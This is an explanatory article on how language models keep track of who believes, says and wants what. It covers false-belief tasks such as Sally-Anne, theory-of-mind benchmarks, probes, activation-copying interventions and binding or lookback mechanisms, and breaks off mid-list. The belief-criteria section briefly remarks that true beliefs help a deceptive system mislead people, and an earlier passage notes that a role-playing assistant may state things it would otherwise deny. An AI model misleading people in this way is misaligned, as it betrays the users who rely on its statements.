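# How language models keep track of who believes, says and wants what

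## Beliefs, claims and goals, and the agents who hold them

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, and so do AI agents that act through tools such as a calendar or a web browser. Much of the text these systems receive comes from people or is about them, such as stories, group chats, email threads and logs of work by several parties. The people in it disagree, miss things, mislead one another and want different outcomes. To answer a question about such a text or act on it, a model needs to perform attribution, which means matching each belief, claim and goal to the party it belongs to.

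An agent here is anything that can hold beliefs or goals, whether a person, a character in a story or an AI system. A belief is what an agent takes to be true, a claim is what it states, and a goal is what it wants to bring about. The agent that has a belief, claim or goal is its holder. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend.

Attribution is hard because five things can differ: what is true, what a person believes, what they say, what they want, and what the model would say if asked. In most conversations these agree, so mistakes go unnoticed.

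### One meeting, two times

Priya, Tom and an AI assistant share a group chat. Priya, who is organising a meeting, writes that it is at 3. Tom reads this and leaves the chat, and a notice records that he has left. He cannot see messages posted while he is away, even after he returns. Priya moves the meeting to 5 and posts the new time. When Tom returns, he asks the assistant to book a room for the meeting.

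| | Before Tom leaves | When Tom asks for a room |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the meeting | 3 | 5 |
| What Priya has claimed | 3 | 3 at first, then 5 |
| What Tom believes | 3 | 3 |
| What Tom wants | no request yet | a room for the meeting |
| What the assistant should state as the time | 3 | 5 |

If asked, Tom would probably say that he wants a room at 3, but he wants it then only because he believes the meeting is at 3. The meeting is now at 5, so the assistant should book the room for 5 and tell Tom that the time has changed. Booking it for 3 would treat Tom's belief as fact. If the assistant booked it for 5 without telling him, he would still believe the meeting was at 3 and would arrive two hours early.

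The assistant could make a different mistake if Priya asks it when Tom thinks the meeting is. Answering "5" would credit Tom with knowledge that only Priya and the assistant have. Psychologists designed the false-belief task to detect this mistake in children.

Before Tom leaves, every time in the table is 3, so a program that repeated the most recently mentioned time would get every question right. An observer can tell whose time a model is giving only after the change.

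Priya's claim settles the time here because she is the organiser, but claims rarely settle the facts they describe. If she had meant 5:30 and typed 5 by mistake, her claim would differ from both her belief and the fact. She might also have lied to Tom about the time if she had wanted him to miss the meeting. The model's own statements raise the same problem, since an assistant playing a role may say things it would otherwise deny.

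### How a conversation reaches the model

The assistant receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, not as a chat window with names and pictures. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which are numbered 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time.

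The software also marks where each turn comes from. In the chat format that *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) describes, every message has one of four roles. The system role holds instructions and constraints, the user role holds input from outside, the assistant role holds the model's own earlier output, and the tool role holds the results of tool calls. Special tokens called role tags mark the boundaries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that these tokens carry structure and no linguistic content. Each model's training sets the convention for them, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents entirely different token sequences for the same role in different model families.

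Role tags of this kind cannot separate Priya from Tom, because both are users. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) used interfaces that had no distinct roles for several people, so its experiments put everyone's messages into one user role and marked each speaker in the text. The three formats tested were the word "says", a colon, and explicit XML tags. In Priya's chat, the role tags separate the assistant's words from the people's, but only the names in the text distinguish one person from another.

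Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two steps in every layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a simple neural network processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum:

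vector after the layer = vector before it + output of attention + output of the network

This running sum at each token is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so information from an early layer can remain available many layers later. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

Attention consists of many heads working in parallel, each of which copies a particular kind of information. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard account. Each head computes a query vector *q* at the current token, and a key vector *k* and a value vector *v* at each token it can read from. The weight on a token is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, transforms it and adds the result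 to the residual stream. The query and keys therefore determine where the head reads from, and the values determine what it copies.

Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so Priya's second message cannot change the vectors at the "3" in her first. When Tom makes his request, the sequence contains both times and the notice that he left. At the end of the sequence, the model has to retrieve the time that fits the question, which is 5 for the booking and 3 for a question about what Tom thinks.

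### Behaviour, probes and interventions

An observer could test whether a model keeps Tom's belief separate from the actual time of the meeting by looking at what the model does, what information its activations encode, and whether the model uses that information. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), distinguishes these three kinds of evidence.

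A behavioural test puts a question to the model and scores the answer. It works on any system, including those whose internals a company keeps private, and experimenters can give people the same test. But a right answer can have several causes. A model might answer "3" because it has kept track of what Tom saw, because its training data contained a near copy of the puzzle, or because it uses a shortcut, such as giving the first time in the text whenever the question contains the word "think". Changing the story helps to distinguish these causes. For instance, if Tom reads Priya's second message on his phone, the right answer becomes 5 and the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Wrong answers are ambiguous too. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model may have the ability being tested and still fail because of the prompt's wording or the required answer format.

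A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. For the meeting example, an experimenter would write many such chats, varying the true time and the absent person's belief independently, and record the residual stream at a chosen token and layer. The experimenter would then train one probe to predict the true time from these activations and another to predict the believed time. If both succeed on new chats, the activations contain the two times separately.

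van Duijn and colleagues attach two cautions to this method. The first is that a powerful probe may work out the answer by itself. They illustrate the problem with a small model that researchers had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the whole board from its activations, but these probes were nonlinear and might have done the computing themselves. A later team recovered the board with linear probes, provided that it labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The model had sorted the pieces by party, which is a useful warning for anyone studying attribution: an experimenter who looks for the wrong categories may miss information that is there.

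The other, more serious caution is that information a probe can read may play no part in the model's answer. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the activations and observes the effect on the output. The experimenter can delete a component, add a chosen direction to the activations (steering), or copy activations from one run of the model into another.

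Prakash and colleagues give a small example of copying. In one story, David fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. Bob isn't in the story, so the model answers "unknown", as instructed. In a second story, identical except that Bob replaces David, the model answers "beer". The experimenters copied the residual-stream vectors for Bob from the second run into the matching place in the first. The model's answer to the first story changed from "unknown" to "beer", even though the text still named David.

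The copied vectors evidently carry information that the model uses to connect the question to the story, but how much we learn from copying them depends on the layer. Copying a name's vector before the first layer amounts to changing the word in the text, so we would learn nothing new from it. The experimenters therefore repeated the copying at different layers and tokens to map where the information is at each stage of the computation.

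A common score for such experiments compares three probabilities of the target answer:

effect = (P after copying − P in the original run) / (P in the other run − P in the original run)

In an invented example, "beer" has a probability of 0.02 in the first run and 0.92 in the second, and copying the activations raises the first probability to 0.83. The effect is then (0.83 − 0.02)/(0.92 − 0.02), or 0.9. A score near 1 means that the copied activations are sufficient to produce the answer, but not that they are necessary, because a model may hold the same information in several places.

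Interventions give the strongest evidence of the three, but also the scarcest, because they require access to a model's internals. Van Duijn and colleagues note that this requirement limits most of this research to small models and narrow tasks. Developers can study their own largest models this way, but outsiders then have trouble repeating the work.

### In what sense a model has beliefs

A model can represent Tom's belief that the meeting is at 3 without sharing it. Whether the model has beliefs of its own is a separate question. Sceptics argue that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's aim with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helps. Predicting text may reward tracking the truth in the same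 way. Experiments are needed to find out whether it has, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open that it has not.

They look for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to produce its output. They propose four criteria for such a state, each of which is a matter of degree.

*Accuracy* requires that the state be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. Beliefs can explain why a model performs well only if many of them are true. But test questions need settled answers, and on settled questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, so a probe can seem to detect truth when it is detecting one of those properties instead. Herrmann and Levinstein had found this kind of problem in probes that other researchers had trained, which separated true from false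 statements with high accuracy on data without negations. When the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

One of the coinciding properties on their list is being believed by most Westerners. If a probe had picked up this property, researchers using it would mistake other people's beliefs for the model's own. The first column of the meeting table has the same defect, because as long as everybody believes the truth, nothing in the data distinguishes the model's view from anyone else's.

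*Coherence* requires that a model's beliefs fit together. A model that takes "Paris is in France" to be true should take its negation to be false, and rephrasing a sentence should not change whether the model takes it to be true. The internal state that represents belief should also work for combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". An experimenter can check coherence without knowing the answers. For example, a model should not take the number of stars in the Milky Way to be both odd and even. But coherence alone doesn't show that a state represents what the model takes to be true, because a state that tracks what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent.

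No one should expect perfectly coherent beliefs from models or people. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact agreement between models and a formal probabilistic theory of belief, and uses the theory as a standard for measuring how far models depart from it. More capable models seem to be more coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared five model families and found that larger and more capable models came closer to revising their probabilities as Bayes' theorem prescribes when they received new evidence.

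*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading the state work across subjects, from cities to numbers. This is partly for convenience, since a model might track truth differently for every topic, and then nobody could read its beliefs on a new one. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity from a study in which the direction in the activations that separated true from false differed between plain statements about cities and negated ones.

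*Use* requires that the model rely on the state as one relies on a belief. For example, a model might recommend taking an umbrella out in the rain rather than a newspaper or an apple. If an experimenter pushed the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence of use. The test is generally harder to run because behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs. True beliefs help an honest system inform people, but they also help a deceptive system mislead them.

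The criteria also apply to a model's representation of Tom's belief, with two adjustments. The representation is accurate if it matches what Tom believes, whether or not he is right. Changing it should change the model's answers about Tom but not its answer about when the meeting is.

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models because they thought the behaviour of 2024 chatbots was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. There is now a good case that behaviour can reveal more than they expected. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions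 or bets. They then inferred a single degree of belief per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers well, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. The result makes "belief" a useful concept for predicting what strong models do, though it covers only yes-or-no questions and does not show where in the model such a belief resides.

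It also raises the question of whether the holder of the belief is the underlying model, the model in one conversation, or a persona the model has taken on. Smolin and Wilder let models reason about a case for a while, split the run into separate continuations and compared the beliefs they inferred from each. The beliefs shifted meaningfully during reasoning, so it can matter which run one is describing. In the simpler case of the group chat, the assistant believes the meeting is at 5, while the same model is answering thousands of other people at the same moment, in conversations where nobody has mentioned Priya.

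## Can models say what another person believes?

Researchers usually put this question to a model with the false-belief task. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983, and its best-known form, the Sally-Anne task, followed two years later:

1. Sally puts her marble in a basket.
2. Sally leaves the room.
3. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box.
4. Sally comes back and wants her marble.

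A child taking the test has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, where she left it. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is, to check that the child has followed the story. Keller and Eisenmann say children develop the ability to predict where Sally will look between the ages of four and six.

If Sally had stayed and watched, she would look in the box. In this true-belief version, as in Priya's chat before the meeting moved, a child can answer correctly just by reporting the facts. The version is still worth including because anyone who always names the old place will get it wrong.

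### From a right answer to a tracked belief

Suppose a model reads the story and answers "the basket". This shows that the model tracks Sally's belief only under three assumptions, each of which can be false. The model must not have seen the story before, the text must contain more than one possible answer, and the model must have chosen between them based on what Sally saw, not on the order of the words.

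The Sally and Anne story appears in many texts, so a model may have memorised the answer. Researchers can control for this by writing new stories. For a later version of his study, the psychologist Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty. New stories rule out recall of the exact text, but a model may still have learned the template they share.

A model may also copy the only place the story names. If Anne moves the marble "somewhere else", that place is the basket. Naming both places equally often controls for this. If the story ends by saying that the basket is now empty, a model that repeats the last place mentioned will be right by accident, which can be controlled for by varying the order in which the places are mentioned.

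Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used stories that apply both of these controls. In one, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or in front of him. Every passage names each place twice. The versions vary which place comes first, which comes last, whether David sees the move, and whether the final sentence begins "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". Twelve stories in 16 versions make 192 passages. Three simple rules would answer as follows:

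| Version | Right answer | Last place named | Where the wine is | Where the wine was at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David is out, fridge named last | garage | fridge | fridge | garage |
| David is out, garage named last | garage | garage | fridge | garage |
| David watches, fridge named last | fridge | fridge | fridge | garage |
| David watches, garage named last | fridge | garage | fridge | garage |

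Each rule is right half the time, the same as guessing. A model that reliably scores above 50% must therefore be sensitive to whether David saw the move, though perhaps only crudely. A model that had learned to name the old place whenever a character goes out would get every passage right. It would fail only if the character found out about the move in some other way.

### The transparent bag

Kosinski began the debate in February 2023 with a paper arguing that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and she cannot see inside. GPT-3.5, then the strongest model he tested, gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% as the continuation of "She believes that the bag is full of". When the text had her open the bag and look inside, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. Kosinski compared its performance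 with that of nine-year-old children. He concluded that one must either accept that such models have theory of mind or doubt the tests psychologists use on people.

Within weeks, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on slightly altered versions of the same stories. Each change should remove the false belief, or at least the reason for it. In the second story in the table, John leaves a cat in a basket, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is at school.

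| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer about the belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam it is popcorn, and she believes the friend | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | old place | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | old place | 97% |
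| Mark phones John to tell him he will move the cat | old place | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | old place | 99% |

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. A machine that answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised a table rather than learned to multiply.

That is a good argument against Kosinski's claim about GPT-3.5, but the model's individual probabilities were unstable in both directions. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 still favoured "popcorn" (58%) to complete the sentence "She loves eating". An early draft of Ullman's paper had reported "chocolate" for that sentence too, and Ullman traced the difference to a stray double space in the prompt.

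The failures also have more than one explanation. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-bag story one step at a time and found that models often missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, spelling out such implications removed many of the errors. A model that fails in this way may be able to represent Sam's belief but lack the information that people can see through clear plastic. This explanation works less well for the question about Mark, because inferring that he knows where he just put the cat doesn't depend on the properties of materials.

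### How people do on the same tests

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 real people, whereas both sides had been comparing models with an idealised person who never makes mistakes. On standard false-belief stories, both people and models scored at or near the maximum. Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that GPT-4's training data probably included these published tests. That criticism has some force for the full set of tests, but Strachan's team also wrote new false-belief stories with the same logic and different content, and scores on those were near perfect too.

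The GPT models again did badly on stories with Ullman-style alterations, but a group of 757 adults also failed on half of the alterations. The adults may have stuck to the familiar script, or they may not have stopped to think about transparency, and Strachan and colleagues could not tell which. Failing some altered items cannot by itself prove that a model lacks theory of mind, because the same reasoning would imply that the adults lack it too.

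In another of their tests, GPT-4's performance depended on the form of the question. Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story did not make this clear. When asked whether it was more likely that she knew or did not know, GPT-4 was right every time. LLaMA2-70B outscored both people and GPT-4 on the original question, despite having a worse grasp than GPT-4 of who knew what. Follow-up tests suggested that it tended to say that characters did not know things, whatever the story.

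The answer key can also be wrong. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, examined ToMi, a widely used set of computer-generated Sally-Anne stories. In one story, Ethan sees an object in a basket in the front yard and goes to the kitchen. Oliver then moves the object. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of people gave the official answer, that Ethan thinks the hat is in the basket, but only 20% gave the official answer when he moved an apple to a pantry. People reasonably assume that a pantry is in the kitchen, where Ethan would see Oliver put the apple away.

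### Stories chosen to make a model fail

Hand-written alterations don't show how common the failures are, or whether the experimenter chose unlucky examples. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) automated the search for hard stories. Each story is a sequence of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact in private. A program updates the facts and every character's beliefs after each action, so it can generate questions with known answers. People who checked 100 of these answers agreed with 99. Some actions have a hidden witness, or a witness who is looking at a phone, so one character can be wrong about what another has seen.

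The search then looks for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It gives each partial story *s* a score and extends the stories with the lowest scores:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and h(s) is lower when random continuations are likely to meet the experimenters' requirements, such as a given number of characters.

The team ran this on three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. On the kind of story that was hardest for each model, GPT-4o answered 9% of questions correctly and the other two about 0%. These results are deliberately the worst cases, and GPT-4o scored as high as 77% on other kinds of story. On a random sample of questions across all kinds, using stories chosen to be hard for the model being tested, GPT-4o scored 61%, Llama 57% and Mixtral 30%. Stories chosen to be hard for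 one model were also hard for another, as GPT-4o scored only 68% on those chosen for Llama.

The models' main difficulty was following the facts, not working out beliefs. About half of the questions had an answer that every character would agree on, so following the facts was enough. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions on which characters differed. The other two models showed the same pattern. A model that has lost track of where the apple is cannot work out who is wrong about it, so a low score on such a test does not show which of the two abilities is missing.

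Training on the generated stories raised a small Llama model's accuracy on ToMi from 68% to 95%. Training worked best when every story contained characters with different beliefs, but in at least 78% of simple stories generated at random, all the characters ended up with the same beliefs. Such differences are probably scarce in ordinary text too. Ullman had anticipated a problem with interpreting results like this one. Once a method for generating variations is published, a model can train on them, and its later success is then weak evidence of what it has learned. The same training brought no gain on a benchmark of long conversations, though Sclar and colleagues attribute this to the conversations' length.

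### Size, training and the word "thinks"

Most of the evidence so far concerns a handful of commercial models whose training data nobody outside can inspect. Trott and colleagues ran the wine story and its relatives on 41 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, from five families. They did not ask for an answer. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places as the next word:

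log odds = log P(old place) − log P(new place)

A positive value counts as choosing the old place. In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4% and the best models reached 74.5%, while 613 people, who each read one passage, were right 82.7% of the time. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Neither the amount of training text nor extra training to follow instructions made a reliable difference in this sample. Seven more models, most with about 70 billion parameters, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%, so size alone did not bring models up to human accuracy.

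The study was partly about people, because if a model that learns only from text behaves as they do, experience of language could in principle explain their behaviour. The best model's log odds accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages. But for all 41 models, adding whether the character had seen the move predicted people's answers better than the model's probabilities alone. Text statistics, at least as these models capture them, therefore explain some of the pattern in people's answers but leave much of the effect of whether the character saw the move unexplained.

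Models match people more closely on the effect of wording. Both named the wine's old location more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David goes to get the wine from the", even when David had seen the wine being moved. The effect's size in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. A plausible reason is that people tend to write "David thinks" when David may be wrong, and a model can learn that association without tracking David's movements.

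In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) studied how this ability develops by giving the 192 passages to copies of models saved at different points in training. They compared the OLMo 2 family with the Pythia family, which was trained on about a tenth as much text. The Pythia models stayed at chance whatever their size, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in training. A model evidently needs both size and a lot of training text to develop this ability.

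Even at the end of the first and longest stage of training, the two larger models beat chance on false-belief passages only when the final sentence contained "thinks". With "goes to get", they did worse than chance because they named the place where the wine really was. Later training on instructions and preferences improved the 13-billion-parameter model in this condition, which is the hardest to pass without attending to the character.

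Rivière and colleagues also asked about Marta, who always knows where the wine is because she moved it. The 13-billion-parameter model favoured the old place after "Marta thinks", and favoured it more strongly when David's belief was false. This repeats Ullman's finding about Mark in a better-controlled design. David's belief affects the model's answer about Marta, which is an error of attribution. The model could usually report where the object had started and ended, and who had moved it. It had learned to do so before it did well on beliefs, as one would expect if tracking these facts supports tracking beliefs. Yet it wrongly named Marta when asked who had originally put the wine in the garage. A reader who did not know who had put it there could hardly explain why David expects to find it there.

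### Newer models and harder tests

These open models are small by current standards, and their scores are a poor guide to how well the best systems perform. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 multiple-choice items covering 46 kinds of task from psychology. Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55% overall, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, scored above 80%. On the kinds of items used in earlier benchmarks, scores clustered between 90% and 100%, so those tests no longer separate good models from very good ones.

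Some tasks remained hard across the 22 models. Second-order false beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look, were much harder than first-order ones. The models did worst on tasks about what another person can perceive from where they stand, with a median accuracy of about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. GPT-5.1's score needs some caution because the model also generated many of the items, and the team revised or discarded items on which human annotators disagreed with its answers.

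The standard false-belief story is now easy for stronger models, and the interesting disagreement is about whether such tests were measuring the right thing.

### Predicting someone and acting on the prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for language models. When we test people by asking them to predict what someone will do, we assume they will also use that prediction when they act. Models do not reliably do so. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind.

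Their example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who makes the same move for 100 rounds. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the difference between the points an ideal player would have earned, r\*, and the points the model earned, r, summed over the rounds:

regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

An ideal player wins every round, while a player who moves at random breaks even on average, 1 point a round short of ideal. When asked, LLaMA-2 70B Chat correctly predicted the opponent's move 92% of the time. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, it would have fallen only 0.12 points a round short of ideal. It actually fell 0.86 short, not much better than random. Mixtral predicted 97% of moves correctly and fell 0.54 short. A simple program that counts past moves fell 0.08 short.

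One reply is that these were weak models. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 played rock-paper-scissors against programs of increasing sophistication, the most advanced of which anticipated that the player was tracking its moves. GPT-5 adjusted to each opponent and did better than the human players. The gap that Riemer and colleagues found is therefore not a permanent feature of language models, but it has not disappeared. In their October 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues still describe models' stated predictions as an inconsistent guide to what the models do.

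Another reply is that a model can be prompted to connect the two. In a second game, an employee decides each day whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. Sohail and colleagues asked some models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about the same as people's. But DeepSeek's payoff also rose, from 18.0 to 25.1, although its predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's rose although its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so some of the improvement may have come from being harder to exploit. A player can do well in a game while being wrong about what the opponent thinks, so games are an uncertain replacement for false-belief questions.

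Riemer and colleagues are right that a model's good score on stories does not justify trusting how it will treat people. *EnactToM*, a 2026 benchmark for AI agents that act in a physical or simulated setting, follows their lead by testing functional theory of mind. But asking a model is still the natural way to test the narrower question of whether it can say what Sally believes.

### What the answers leave open

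*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces much of the dispute to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. The first requires a model to infer the same mental states from an action as people do, and the second requires it to use the same process to infer them. Those who credit models with theory of mind mostly show that the inferred states match, while those who deny it mostly use altered stories to argue that the processes differ. Both can be right, since different processes can give the same answers on every story tried so far.

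Hu and colleagues compare this with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead touches the dot after seeing its reflection. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for animals. Ullman had given a similar answer to Kosinski's dilemma. A test can be sound for children but doubtful for machines, because we also know something about how each is built and how much text it has learned from.

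More controls can narrow the possible explanations. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend working like researchers on animal minds, who build a case by ruling out simpler explanations one at a time. Pang and colleagues would start with associative learning, which Kosinski's own control stories did not rule out.

A model's correct answers about Sally's belief don't show whether it uses a separate method for beliefs or a general one for anything out of date. If someone photographs the marble in the basket and Anne then moves it to the box, the photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief, although a photograph has no mind. A model could be right about both with either method. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, intervened on a model's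 attention heads and found that largely the same heads were at work in both cases.

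## How a model links a belief to its holder

Suppose that Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. A model's activations could represent all six items (two people, two containers and two drinks) without representing which of them go together. If the model added up one vector for each item, the total would be the same if Bob and Carla swapped drinks. Similarly, Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that an unordered collection of the digits 2, 1 and 7 does not distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. Keeping track of what goes with what is called the binding problem. A model that gets it wrong will attribute Carla's belief to Bob, even if it has learned a lot about beliefs in general.

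Binding differs from recalling a fact. Training can store the link between Paris and France in a model's parameters, but the link between a bottle and what Bob put in it appears only in the story. The model has to build that link in its activations as it processes the story, then retrieve it to answer a question.

### From binding IDs to ordering IDs

The first detailed account came from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* In their main example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. They proposed that the model gives Alice and France one abstract tag, which they called a binding ID, and gives Bob and Thailand another. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his. The tags are vectors, and the model attaches them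 by addition:

vector at a country = vector for the country itself + tag for its pair

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts. They then added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which swapped the tags but left the countries where they were. The accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because it now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect, while random vectors of the same length changed nothing. As expected, swapping the tags on both the names and the countries brought accuracy back to at least 97%.

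The tags also worked outside the texts they came from. In a version with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from a task about coloured shapes, and the model still answered 71% of questions correctly. It scored 88% with tags from the original task, and guessing would score 33%. But Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering format in which the model linked names and attributes differently.

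*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), by Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui, clarified what the tags consist of. The three researchers found that a small set of directions in the activations mainly encodes order, meaning whether an item is the first of its kind in the text, the second, and so on. Changing the activations along these directions changed which attribute the model assigned to which entity. Tags of this kind are now usually called ordering IDs. An ordering ID differs from a word's location in the text, because once "first" is part of a name's vector, it stays with that vector. Feng and Steinhardt had earlier altered the signals that encode each token's position, moving the two names past each other, and the answers barely changed.

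*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) investigated why training produces such tags, using small networks trained from scratch on a similar pairing task. Binding IDs emerged more reliably when the vocabulary was larger and when particular words were less tied to particular roles. A plausible reason is that a network can memorise a few recurring pairs but needs a general method when almost any name may go with almost any attribute. Binding IDs emerged even in a simple network without attention, so the training data seem to matter more here than the network's design.

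### Stories built for interventions

Prakash and colleagues extended this work from capitals to beliefs. Existing theory-of-mind stories were unsuitable because changing one detail often makes the rest of the story incoherent. In one story from the earlier benchmark BigToM, opening a gate causes a flood, so the flood no longer makes sense if the gate stays closed. Prakash and colleagues therefore built CausalToM, a set of very simple stories in which they could change any character, container or drink independently.

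In the story of Bob's beer and Carla's coffee, Bob acts first and both containers are opaque. The question is what one character believes is in one of the containers. Under the prompt's rules, characters form beliefs only about their own actions and what they can observe, and the answer is "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. So Bob believes the bottle contains beer, but the right answer to what he believes is in the cup is "unknown".

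Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95% of these questions correctly. Many smaller models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 72%, and only 31% when the story also specified who could observe whom.

### The lookback mechanism

Prakash and colleagues found that a model labels the information in a story so that it can retrieve the right piece later. They call this a lookback. The question comes after the story, and preparing an answer to every possible question in advance would be wasteful.

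A cloakroom works in much the same way. The attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the other half to the guest, and the matching numbers later bring the two together. A lookback has four parts:

| Part | In the model | In the cloakroom |
|---|---|---|
| Source | the reference information that the model copies | the ticket number |
| Address | a copy stored at an earlier token, next to the payload | the half pinned to the coat |
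| Pointer | a copy carried to a later token, where the model needs the payload | the guest's half |
| Payload | the information to retrieve | the coat |

An attention head matches the pointer to its address, computing its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. The pointer and its address can be different vectors, as long as the resulting query and key match closely. The head then copies the payload from the token with the matching address.

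Here is how Llama-3-70B answers the question of what Bob believes the bottle contains:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at the story's names and containers carry ordering IDs. Bob is the first character and the bottle is the first container. Carla and the cup are the second of each.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vectors at the drinks carry copies of these IDs. At "beer" there is an address, "first character, first container", and next to it a payload, "first drink". At "coffee" there is the same information with "second" throughout.
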